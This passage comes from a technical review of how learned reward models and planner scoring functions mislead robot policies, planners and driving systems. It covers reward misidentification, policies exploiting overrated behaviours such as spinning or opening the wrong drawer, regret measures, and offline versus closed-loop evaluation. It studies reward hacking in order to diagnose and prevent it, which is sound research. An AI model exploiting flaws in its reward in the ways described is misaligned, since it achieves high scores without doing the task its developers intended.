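*Goodhart in the Planner* gives a bound that a developer can apply to a particular amount of optimisation. Let w be the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of a rollout, and σ_e the standard deviation of the model's error over the initial rollouts. Then

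|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ_e · √( average of (w − 1)² )

where the average is also over the initial rollouts. The paper proves this for the candidates of a planner, but the argument works for any such reweighting. In the example, σ_e is 1.19. At β = 2, the square root is 1.02 and the predicted gain is 3.9, so the true gain must be at least 2.7. At β = 0.25, the square root is 9.8 and the bound of 11.7 exceeds the predicted gain of 5.9, so there is no guarantee of any improvement. The obstacle in practice is that nobody knows σ_e without true returns to compare.

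### Policies that the learned reward rates above better ones

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic demonstration in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), bringing food on a spoon to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). To obtain runs of varied quality, they replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Their largest data set contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs, with each pair labelled from the true reward.

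They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged three seeds. In each cell below, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first:

| Task | Test accuracy | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
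| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher return. The learning algorithm had therefore maximised the reward it was given, and the fault lay in the reward.

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. The reward model had correctly ranked recorded runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target. But in the recordings, faster rotation went with slightly higher true reward, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, so even a small weight produced a large reward. In Feeding, the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. This reward works while the spoon approaches from the front, as in most recorded runs, but it also encourages moving the spoon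 behind the person's head.

Training the reward model on more comparisons did not reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the same increase raised the policy's success rate from 6 to 60 percent.

Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on verdicts from a simulated judge who sometimes chose the worse run. In Feeding, they compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions. On the recorded data, the reward learned from noisy verdicts was closer to the true one than the reward learned from perfect verdicts (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies visited during training, the order reversed (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer who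 checked only the recorded data would have picked the reward that was less accurate on those states.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was a partial exception. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly gave a much higher score to the policy trained on the true reward than to the policy trained on the learned reward. The second policy still performed poorly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the reinforcement learning algorithm. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

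In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting weights and studied the failures that followed. Most earlier work had judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. One plausible cause of the failures is that comparisons collected during training correct the reward only in states the first policy visited, and a new policy may visit others.

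### Failures that look like progress

A reward model can also overrate behaviour more ordinary than spinning. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots overrate failures that resemble progress because they were trained on too few real failures. They tested three models on RoboArena, a collection of real robot runs with human scores. The models ranked 72 to 77 percent of pairs the same way as humans for simple picking and placing, but only 52 to 62 percent for tool use, little better than guessing. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, yet two of the models keep raising the reward.

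Tian and colleagues measured only rankings, whereas Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such rewards in *CriticHack*. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several, and Robometer, the reward model described earlier, supplied the reward. On the initial policy's runs, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850, but the AUROC was only 0.539 for separating successes from runs that opened the upper drawer instead. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

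Five training runs with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When the simulator's measure of task completion supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 8.3 percent before training and 10.0 percent after training on task completion.

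This happened even though Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score. Luo and colleagues explain it with the same exponential reweighting as in the example of the hidden target. When optimisation is weak, the frequency p(c) of an outcome c changes according to

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = (mean reward of c) − (mean reward of all rollouts)

Before training, the mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, so training made both more common and low-scoring failures less common.

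They then tested the explanation on a task in which the robot stacks a red cube on a block and must ignore a second cube. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

### Accuracy between states can hide errors between actions

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found a policy that declined while the model's pairwise accuracy stayed the same. Yu's method starts eight simulated trajectories from the same state and compares, at chosen time steps, what happens in each from then on. An action gets credit equal to its trajectory's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of opponents. A *critic*, a network trained on the same comparisons, predicts each result from the two current states alone. The method subtracts this prediction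 as a baseline, so that being in a better state earns no credit:

credit = average of (observed result − result predicted from the two states)

The subtraction could bias the update if the critic had already trained on the current comparisons.

In another version, called *model-only*, a learned network scored each action in a state and the observed results no longer entered the credit directly. This policy learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then declined steadily, while the critic's pairwise accuracy stayed at about 0.67. The average final returns after 3 million steps, over ten seeds, were:

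| Source of credit | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Observed comparisons | 1,481 ± 162 | 1,881 ± 414 |
| Observed comparisons with the state critic | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,114 ± 171 |
| Learned model only | 798 ± 193 | 522 ± 226 |
| True reward (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 4,488 ± 1,026 | 1,761 ± 302 |

Yu's explanation is that accuracy between states does not measure errors between actions. Consider four situations for the pushing arm, with invented values:

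| Situation | True value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Block near, careful push | 10 | 9 |
| Block near, hard push | 9 | 10 |
| Block far, careful push | 4 | 3 |
| Block far, hard push | 3 | 4 |

The model ranks all four near-far pairs correctly and both same-state pairs wrongly, for an accuracy of 67 percent (the match with Yu's figure is a coincidence). The arm has to choose a push from the block's current position, and this model makes it choose the worse one every time. Yu's trajectories diverge soon after their shared start, so very few of the comparisons test two actions from the same state.

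Stale data cannot be the whole explanation, because the network received new comparisons from the current policy at every update. Another version that combined the learned action values with the observed comparisons did not decline. This supports Yu's advice to keep using the observed result when assigning credit, although the experiment did not directly measure accuracy between actions.

Learned models do not always fail in this way. In the same study, Yu also fitted a step-by-step reward model to comparisons from the five most recent updates and trained a policy on it with PPO. The policy reached a return of 2,371 on HalfCheetah and 1,827 on Hopper, close to the results with observed comparisons and a critic. The reward model's pairwise accuracy on these two tasks was 99 to 100 percent. On a simulated lunar lander, its accuracy was only 70 percent, and the policy did significantly worse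 than one trained directly on comparisons (205 against 262).

In a smaller experiment, a language model compared text descriptions of landings, with the added requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, it preferred the left landing in 98 percent of left-right pairs, but every policy trained on its judgments crashed in every episode. The test pairs compared landings, whereas nearly all comparisons early in training were between two crashes, and the descriptions omitted the speeds needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact. When the descriptions included speeds and leg contact, all five policies learned to finish on the left, but only 27 percent of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92 percent when the comparisons were computed from the true objective.

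### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model can also hold a policy back without pointing it in the wrong direction. If the scores of everything the policy currently does are nearly equal, the updates are tiny, however accurate the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this for policies that choose outputs with a softmax function, as language models do. If V is the average variance of the reward over the initial policy's own outputs, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

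V^(−1/3)

with the other properties of the policy and the training held constant. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

To see the effect, suppose the arm makes a firm push or a gentle push with equal probability, and almost never misses the block or knocks it off the table. Two reward models score these behaviours on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Behaviour, from best to worst | Current frequency | Model 1 | Model 2 |
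|---|---|---|---|
| Firm push | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gentle push | 50% | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Miss | almost never | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Knock off the table | almost never | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | *6 of 6* | *3 of 6* |
| *Variance for current policy* | | *0.0001* | *1* |

A softmax policy with one adjustable number per push learns at a rate proportional to the difference in reward between the two common pushes, which is 0.02 under Model 1 and 2 under Model 2. With exact updates and a step size of 0.1, the policy needs about 33 updates to choose the firm push 90 percent of the time under Model 2, and about 3,300 under Model 1. Model 2's three mistakes all involve behaviour the arm hardly ever produces.

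Multiplying Model 1's scores by 100 would fix this example, but with a real reward model, enlarging such small differences would also enlarge any errors of similar size.

The paper also shows that, for simplified policies with a separate parameter for every output, training can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others. The initial policy can also affect which of two reward models leads to faster training.

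The researchers tested the effect by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made one reward model by compressing the differences between the true rewards while preserving the ranking, so it had an accuracy of 100 percent but a variance of 0.111. The true reward rose much more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, including one with 66 percent accuracy on the policy's own outputs and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. That advantage can be temporary. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may decline.

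### What the remedies cost

**Labelling the policy's new rollouts** addresses the change of distribution directly. *Goodhart in the Planner* allowed 500 comparisons for a drawer-opening task. Using half of them on the planner's own runs raised the true return from 504 to 834. In the language-model experiments just described, reward models trained only on the policy's own outputs ranked 66.0 percent of pairs of such outputs correctly, compared with 58.7 percent for models trained on existing data. But they ranked only 63.0 percent of the existing pairs correctly, compared with 76.2 percent for the models trained on that data. Training on a mixture with three quarters new pairs lost little accuracy on either set, with 65.6 percent on the policy's outputs and 73.2 percent on the existing data.

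New labels did not fix the policies of Tien and colleagues. They repeatedly collected ten rollouts, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low and the policy still performed poorly. This method also needs judges throughout training, and a physical robot has to perform a harmful action before anyone can label it as bad. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead proposes keeping a language reward model up to date by giving it access to the policy's changing internal states.

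Keeping the policy close to a reference requires no new labels, but the developer has to choose the penalty's strength, β. In the hidden-target example, β = 2 raised the true return from 5.9 to 9.3. If the reward model had scored the hiding runs at 20 instead of 12, its accuracy on the recordings would still be 96 percent, but the same β would lower the true return to 2.5. A developer therefore cannot use pairwise accuracy to determine how strong the penalty should be.

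A strong penalty also prevents improvement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the optimum also permits large deviations, which can make the best responses much less likely. In the setting it analyses, the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after most of this damage is done. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour that a separate network identified as unlike the recordings, and results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network as well.

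Giving a reward model examples of failure can correct its scores. Tian and colleagues did this with one of their three reward models before asking it to score new runs. Written descriptions of failures barely helped, but adding videos improved its ranking accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. Pouring and tool use also required examples of how the reward should fall over time, which brought a gain of about 10 percent.

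Real failures take up robot time and can damage equipment or endanger people, and many data sets discard the failures that do occur. Estimating the reward model's uncertainty might take fewer resources, but Tian and colleagues argue that data containing only successes make it extremely hard to estimate how often a model will approve of a failure. They answer the objection that cameras miss forces and touch by noting that human evaluators recognised the same failures from video.

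The judge can also supply the missing information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people add a short reason to each comparison, such as that the robot picked up the large box. Training the reward model to follow these reasons made it rely less on features that merely accompany preferred runs, but each comparison takes the judge more effort.

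In simulation, Luo and colleagues corrected the reward without any new labels. After each run, they returned the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. The robot could no longer earn reward by opening the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own completion signal. The method requires a simulator that can move individual objects, and it removes only rewards that come from moving the wrong ones.

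One proposed check before training is to run the initial policy, sort its failures by type, and see whether any type scores above the rollouts it could replace. The same work reports nine training studies, and the check correctly predicted the outcome of all nine, although two of the predictions were made only after training. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The developer has to know in advance which failures to look for, and the check cannot find behaviour that the initial policy never produces.

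## Is average ranking accuracy enough when a planner must pick one action?

The planner described earlier uses a world model to predict where each candidate action sequence would lead, carries out the first part of the highest-scoring one, and then plans again. The score therefore determines the action, with no policy training in between.

Many recent world models are *latent*. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the model predicts the embedding that the actions would produce. The usual score is the squared distance from this prediction to the embedding of a goal image, where smaller is better. The score can also come from preference training, as in *Traj-LeWM*.

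### 98 percent of the pairs right, and the worst push every time

Suppose the arm has 100 candidate pushes, and the scorer puts the worst one first and orders the other 99 perfectly. The arm then carries out the worst push every time, even though the scorer does well on average measures. Of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, the scorer is wrong only about the 99 that contain the worst push, so its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent. Its rank correlation with the true order is 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

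With K candidates, the share of wrong pairs is 2/K. Increasing K to 300 therefore raises accuracy to 99.3 percent, but the planner behaves as badly as before. With 100 candidates, a scorer that puts the best one first and the other 99 in reverse order gets 2 percent of the pairs right, yet the planner always picks the best candidate.

*Top-1 accuracy*, or Hit@1, is the share of decisions in which the top-scored candidate is truly the best. It counts a near miss the same as a disaster, so researchers also measure *regret*, the value lost by the choice. With Q(a) for the true value of candidate a, f(a) for its score and a_f for the candidate with the highest score,

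regret = max Q(a) − Q(a_f)

If the 100 pushes are worth 1 to 100 points, the scorer above has a regret of 99, compared with an average of 49.5 for a random choice. Dividing 99 by 49.5 gives a *normalised regret* of 2, where 0 is a perfect scorer and 1 is the average for random choice.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves a bound that shows which errors matter. Let e(a) = f(a) − Q(a) be the error on candidate a, and a\* the best candidate. Because a_f has the highest score, f(a_f) ≥ f(a\*), and therefore

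regret ≤ e(a_f) − e(a\*)

The paper states this for choosing among whole policies, but the proof applies to any list of options. Overrating every candidate by 5 points does no harm because the errors cancel. The loss depends on how far the scorer overrates the chosen candidate relative to the best one. Pairwise accuracy gives the comparison between those two candidates the same weight as each of the other 4,949 comparisons.

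### Why a harder search finds overrated candidates

If a fraction p of the possible candidates are bad but outscore everything else, a set of K random candidates contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

In the earlier hidden-target example, the 1 percent of rollouts that hide the target score 12 but are worth 0, while successes score 10. Let a planner draw K rollouts in the same proportions as the recordings and pick the one with the highest score:

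| Candidates | Planner hides the target | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 11.9 | 0.5 |

Ordinary noise in the scores does not cause such a collapse. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the top-scored of 100 candidates is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best candidate is on average 2.5 standard deviations better, so the planner's choice falls short of the best, but it still improves as the planner searches more candidates. The decline in the table requires a group of bad candidates that score high enough to beat the good ones.

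Ayushman Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, found this decline in *contrastive critics*. Given a state and action, these networks learn to distinguish goals that the robot later reached from unrelated ones. On eight simulated tasks, two standard kinds did this with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. But this test compares goals for a fixed action, whereas a planner compares actions for a fixed goal. For example, a direct route and a detour may both be easy to match to the right goal.

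Singh then built a problem in which a point moves one step across a plane and the exact value of every step is known. The training data contained only short steps, while 71 percent of the 256 candidates were longer. Three contrastive critics had average regrets of 0.64, 0.86 and 0.98, compared with 0.57 for random choice, although the best critic varied too much between training runs to distinguish it from random choice. A network trained to predict graded values had a regret of 0.08. As the number of candidates grew, the contrastive critics chose steps that they scored higher but that had lower true values.

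In a simulated maze with 64 candidates per decision, the two standard contrastive critics had normalised regrets of 0.66 and 1.15, and the value network had 0.04. The last figure makes the value network look better than it is, because true value was estimated using the same family of learning methods. When Singh executed one chosen action and let a common policy finish the run, the value network did not detectably outperform the better critic.

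With more candidates, other planners stop improving or exploit their world model's errors more. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that when a robot policy proposed the candidates, success on seven tasks peaked at sixteen of them. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that, under some conditions, planners choose the actions their world model overrates most, and that a larger search makes this worse.

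### Is the prediction wrong, or the score?

A planner can misrank candidates because the world model predicts the wrong outcome or because the score misjudges a correctly predicted one. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) separates the two errors in a simulator by executing each candidate from the same restored starting state and scoring the image it actually led to. If the ranking becomes good, the error came from the predictor; otherwise, it came from the distance between embeddings used as the score.

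One test used the block-pushing task Push-T, with 32 scripted pushes from each of 618 starts. The score, based on distance from the goal image, picked the best push in 2.4 percent of cases, below the 5.8 percent expected from a random ranking (ties raise this above 1 in 32). With real outcomes instead of predicted ones, it picked the best push in 20.7 percent of cases, so the predictor had lost information that the ranking needed. Even then, the score picked a worse push about four times out of five. The improvement also doesn't show that the score responds to the goal, because all goal images in this test show the block in the same place, and scoring against the goal image from another start still gave 18.3 percent.

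Scripted pushes are not what a planner normally chooses among. Zhang and Li's main experiment used candidates from the planner's own search, with true cost based on each task's success criterion. The search ran in rounds, like that of *Traj-LeWM*. For one of the two models they tested, the normalised regret was:

| Task | First round of search | Last round | Last round, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
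| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| MetaWorld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Here the score beat random choice on Push-T, so the result with scripted pushes does not describe the planner as a whole. Almost all the regret came from the predictor in PointMaze, a ball-and-maze task, but almost none did in Push-T, so a better world model there would barely improve the choice among the final candidates. In three of the four tasks, the score ranked candidates clearly less well in the last round than in the first. Several rounds of selection by the same score had left similar candidates, and Zhang and Li suggest that the remaining differences are those the score captures worst.

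After a small search in PointMaze, at least one of the 64 final candidates reached the goal in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the top-scored candidate did so in only 56.2 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for a random one. After the published system's much larger search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7 percent of episodes and a random one in 76.9 percent. The score had already guided that larger search, and using it to pick among the final candidates no longer helped.

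The larger search still helped in Push-T, where it raised the success of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 percent with the same score, mainly because the small search seldom found a successful sequence. The benefit of finding good candidates there outweighed any harm from overrated ones. In PointMaze, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent after the large search, and to 89.6 percent after the small one. Closed-loop success can therefore be high even when the score often ranks the wrong candidate first.

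For tasks with a known solution, *Search or Scoring?* describes scoring that solution with the planner's own cost, which takes less work than executing every candidate. If the solution scores better than the failed plan, the search never found it. If it scores worse, a more thorough search would still not select it.

### The same model ranks some candidates well and others at random

A scorer's accuracy also depends on where the candidates come from. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one world model on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From each of 300 states, they executed eight candidates from each of three sources. *Recorded* candidates came from similar situations in the training data. *Search* candidates came from a planner that adjusts actions step by step to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. *Proposals* came from a network that had learned from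 recordings which actions lead from one state to another.

| Candidates | Rank correlation | Best one chosen | True error of the choice | Average underestimate of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5 percent of the time, so the model's ranking of the search candidates was no better than chance. The search had lowered every candidate's predicted error, largely by exploiting the model's mistakes. On 720 states, the first 10 adjustment steps lowered the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the true error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

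A developer who tested this model only on recordings would see a correlation of 0.41 but learn nothing about how it performs inside the planner. The model ranked the recorded candidates most accurately, but they led to the worst choices because nobody had selected them for the current goal, so even a good ranking led to a poor action.

Liu and colleagues then changed how the planner generated candidates, without changing the world model. Across three trained models, the original search succeeded in 67.6 percent of episodes. Executing a single proposal without comparing alternatives succeeded in 44.7 percent, and using the model to choose among many proposals raised this to 78.7 percent. Adjusting the proposals in five short steps before the choice, with a penalty for moving far from the originals, raised success to 89.1 percent.

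Ranking cannot help when every candidate has the same outcome. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined a robot policy for simulated kitchens that generates actions together with an image of their expected result. At each of 48 decisions, they executed 16 candidates and let the same policy finish every run. At 42 of the decisions, all 16 runs succeeded or all 16 failed. Random choice succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. The whole difference came from the other six decisions. Choosing by the three scores they tested gave success rates of 66.7 to 68.8 percent. Six decisions are too few to show that the scores were worse than chance, but in a further test on 64 decisions, the best score reached only 51.6 percent, against 50.2 percent for random choice and 59.4 percent for a perfect one.

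### How a critic that is right 57 percent of the time can help

When a planner chooses between two actions, a mistake costs exactly the difference between their values. Average regret is therefore

average of |Q(a) − Q(b)| over all decisions, counting correct choices as zero

Suppose the pushing arm faces a near-tie in 80 percent of its decisions and a clear difference in the rest:

| | Difference in value | Critic 1 is right | Critic 2 is right |
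|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties (80%) | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Clear cases (20%) | 10 | 95% | 50% |
| *Pairwise accuracy* | | *59%* | *90%* |
| *Average regret* | | *0.14* | *1.00* |

Random choice has a regret of 1.04. Critic 1 removes most of that regret with only 59 percent accuracy, while Critic 2 removes almost none of it despite 90 percent accuracy.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated a critic much like Critic 1. Their agent is a language model that plays a text game of household tasks, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The critic estimates the probability of eventual success from a given state. At every step, the agent proposed four actions, the researchers tried each distinct one in a copy of the game, and the agent took the action whose next state had the highest estimate.

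Over 274 games, this raised the success rate to 70.4 percent, from 56.9 percent when the agent took the most frequent of its four proposals. The agent reached only 59.5 percent when it took an action that finished the task whenever one was available, and the most frequent proposal otherwise. Most of the gain therefore came from better choices earlier in the task.

Yet the critic ranked only 57 percent of 195 same-state pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53 percent in the half of the pairs where its two estimates were closest and 71 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three test continuations and the other failed in all three, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the critic making most of its mistakes on choices that matter little.

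The 57 percent probably also understates the critic's ability, because three continuations per action give only a rough estimate of which action is better. If the true success rates are 60 and 50 percent, and the two actions' success counts differ, the better action has the higher count only 63 percent of the time. Even a perfect critic would score no higher than that on such pairs. The agent also makes up to 40 decisions per game, so small advantages can add up.

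Gao and colleagues then replaced the copy of the game with a world model's predictions, and success was still 66.4 percent. The model exactly predicted 99.7 percent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. In a further experiment, they used the resulting choices as training labels. One round of training raised the agent's success when acting alone from 57.1 to 65.3 percent, while training on the most frequent proposal instead left it at 56.9 percent. Their full training method weights each comparison according to how often recent comparisons with a similar difference in estimates agreed with real outcomes.

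### Replacing the score without retraining the world model

If the world model predicts well and the score is at fault, changing the score should be enough. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in TwoRoom, a simulation in which an agent often has to pass through a door to reach its goal. When the score was the usual distance between embeddings, the planner reached 7.0 percent of distant goals. Li and colleagues kept the world model and the search, but replaced the distance with a small network trained on pairs of frames from recorded runs to estimate how many time steps separate two images. Success rose to 96.7 percent, and fell to zero when they shuffled the network's training labels.

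The embeddings contained the agent's position, but position accounted for less than 1 percent of the squared distance, and differences irrelevant to the task outweighed it. On a related set of goals, planning with the original score succeeded in 1.7 percent of episodes, and a much larger search succeeded in 2.5 percent. Measuring distance only along the directions that encode position raised the success rate to 90.8 percent.

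Li and colleagues also had several scores rank the same candidates, and compared the rankings with success in closed loop:

| Score | Rank correlation | Percentile rank given to the best candidate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.01 | 39.0 | 7.0% |
| Distance with learned weights | 0.28 | 18.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear score | 0.35 | 17.8 | 15.3% |
| Estimated time steps | 0.68 | 3.8 | 97.0% |
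| Path length between decoded positions | 0.86 | 0.6 | 93.3% |

A low percentile is good. Large improvements in ranking went with large improvements in success, but when two scores had similar success rates, the correlation did not predict which score had the higher rate. The differences within these pairs are small enough to be chance.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) found a similar failure in other trained versions of the same type of model. The distance between embeddings stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from its goal and fell slightly beyond 120, so moving away from the goal could improve the score. For goals 100 steps away, scoring by estimated time steps to the goal raised success from 26 to 98 percent of 50 episodes. Scoring by decoded position reached 88 percent, although it tracked true distance more closely than the time estimate did (a correlation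 of 0.99 against 0.82). Straight-line distance ignores the wall between the rooms, but the time estimate was 24 percent higher for goals across the wall than for equally distant goals in the same room.

The order reversed on the model's original published weights, where the time estimate reached 34 percent and decoded position reached 70 percent. That model's predicted embeddings drifted further from those of real images, and the time-estimating network was unreliable on them even after Singh added predicted embeddings to its training data. A learned score has to work on the predictions the planner gives it. Singh's results come from one simple environment and one training run per model.

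A new score helps less when something else limits the planner. In Push-T, Li and colleagues trained a score on the true positions of the objects and combined it with the original distance. The combined score ranked candidates much better, but success rose only from 40.0 to 52.7 percent on one set of harder goals and from 16.0 to 22.0 percent on another. Zhang and Li rebuilt the time-step score for PointMaze, where it halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates. But when it reranked the planner's own candidates, success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes. This may be because, in their earlier PointMaze test, the original distance already ranked real outcomes almost perfectly and most of the error came from the predictor, which a new score leaves unchanged.

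## How well do offline scores predict closed-loop performance?

In PointMaze, a score that halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates made the running planner slightly worse. We can't tell from one case how often offline and closed-loop results disagree, so researchers score many systems offline, run them all in closed loop, and compare the two rankings. The systems may be different designs or *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved at different stages of training.

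Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. Rank n systems by each score, and let d be the difference between a system's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Exactly opposite orders give −1.

### Eight driving systems

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 15 self-driving systems, eight of which had scores on both an offline and a closed-loop benchmark.

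The offline benchmark, NAVSIM, uses recordings of real traffic. A system plans the next four seconds, and a program works out where the plan would take the car while everybody else moves as recorded. The score is

no collision × stays on road × (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

In Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, each system drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to it. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

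| System | Offline score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

SafeDrive ranks two places lower in closed loop than offline, and four other systems move by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. The offline score orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. It wrongly ranks SafeDrive above Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and DriveSuprim above SparseDriveV2.

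Eight systems are too few to determine the correlation precisely. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval,

tanh( artanh(ρ) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) )

gives a range from about 0.55 to 0.98. It also treats the systems as independent, although three of the eight designs share an author.

Even a high correlation leaves closely matched systems hard to order. Suppose both scores are normally distributed with correlation r, and one system leads another offline by k standard deviations. It is also better in closed loop with probability Φ( rk / √(2(1 − r²)) ):

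| Correlation | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 54% | 68% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 61% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 0.98 | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The wide spread among the eight systems therefore raises the correlation. Without the three that scored lowest offline, ρ drops to 0.60, and offline scores put three of the remaining ten pairs in the wrong order. This weaker correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing among the strongest current systems.

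Closed-loop scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues report that Bench2Drive scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. If 5 points is the standard deviation, a system that is truly 6 points better will score lower in about one in five single-run comparisons. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 are 6 points apart, so their true order is uncertain.

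Older offline scores, which measure the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, predicted closed-loop performance less well. Across seven systems, the correlation between this error and the driving score was −0.36, where −1 would be ideal, and it was not statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest driving score. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that such errors often fail to capture collision avoidance, progress along the route, or recovery from the system's own mistakes.

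### Why the two orders differ

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which the simulator penalises as slow driving, but their own data count against this explanation. The version of the driving score they use for the eight systems reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive also had a higher progress sub-score (84.3) than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), the two systems that overtook it. It beat both on every sub-score that varied between systems, so no reweighting of the sub-scores could have ranked it below either of them.

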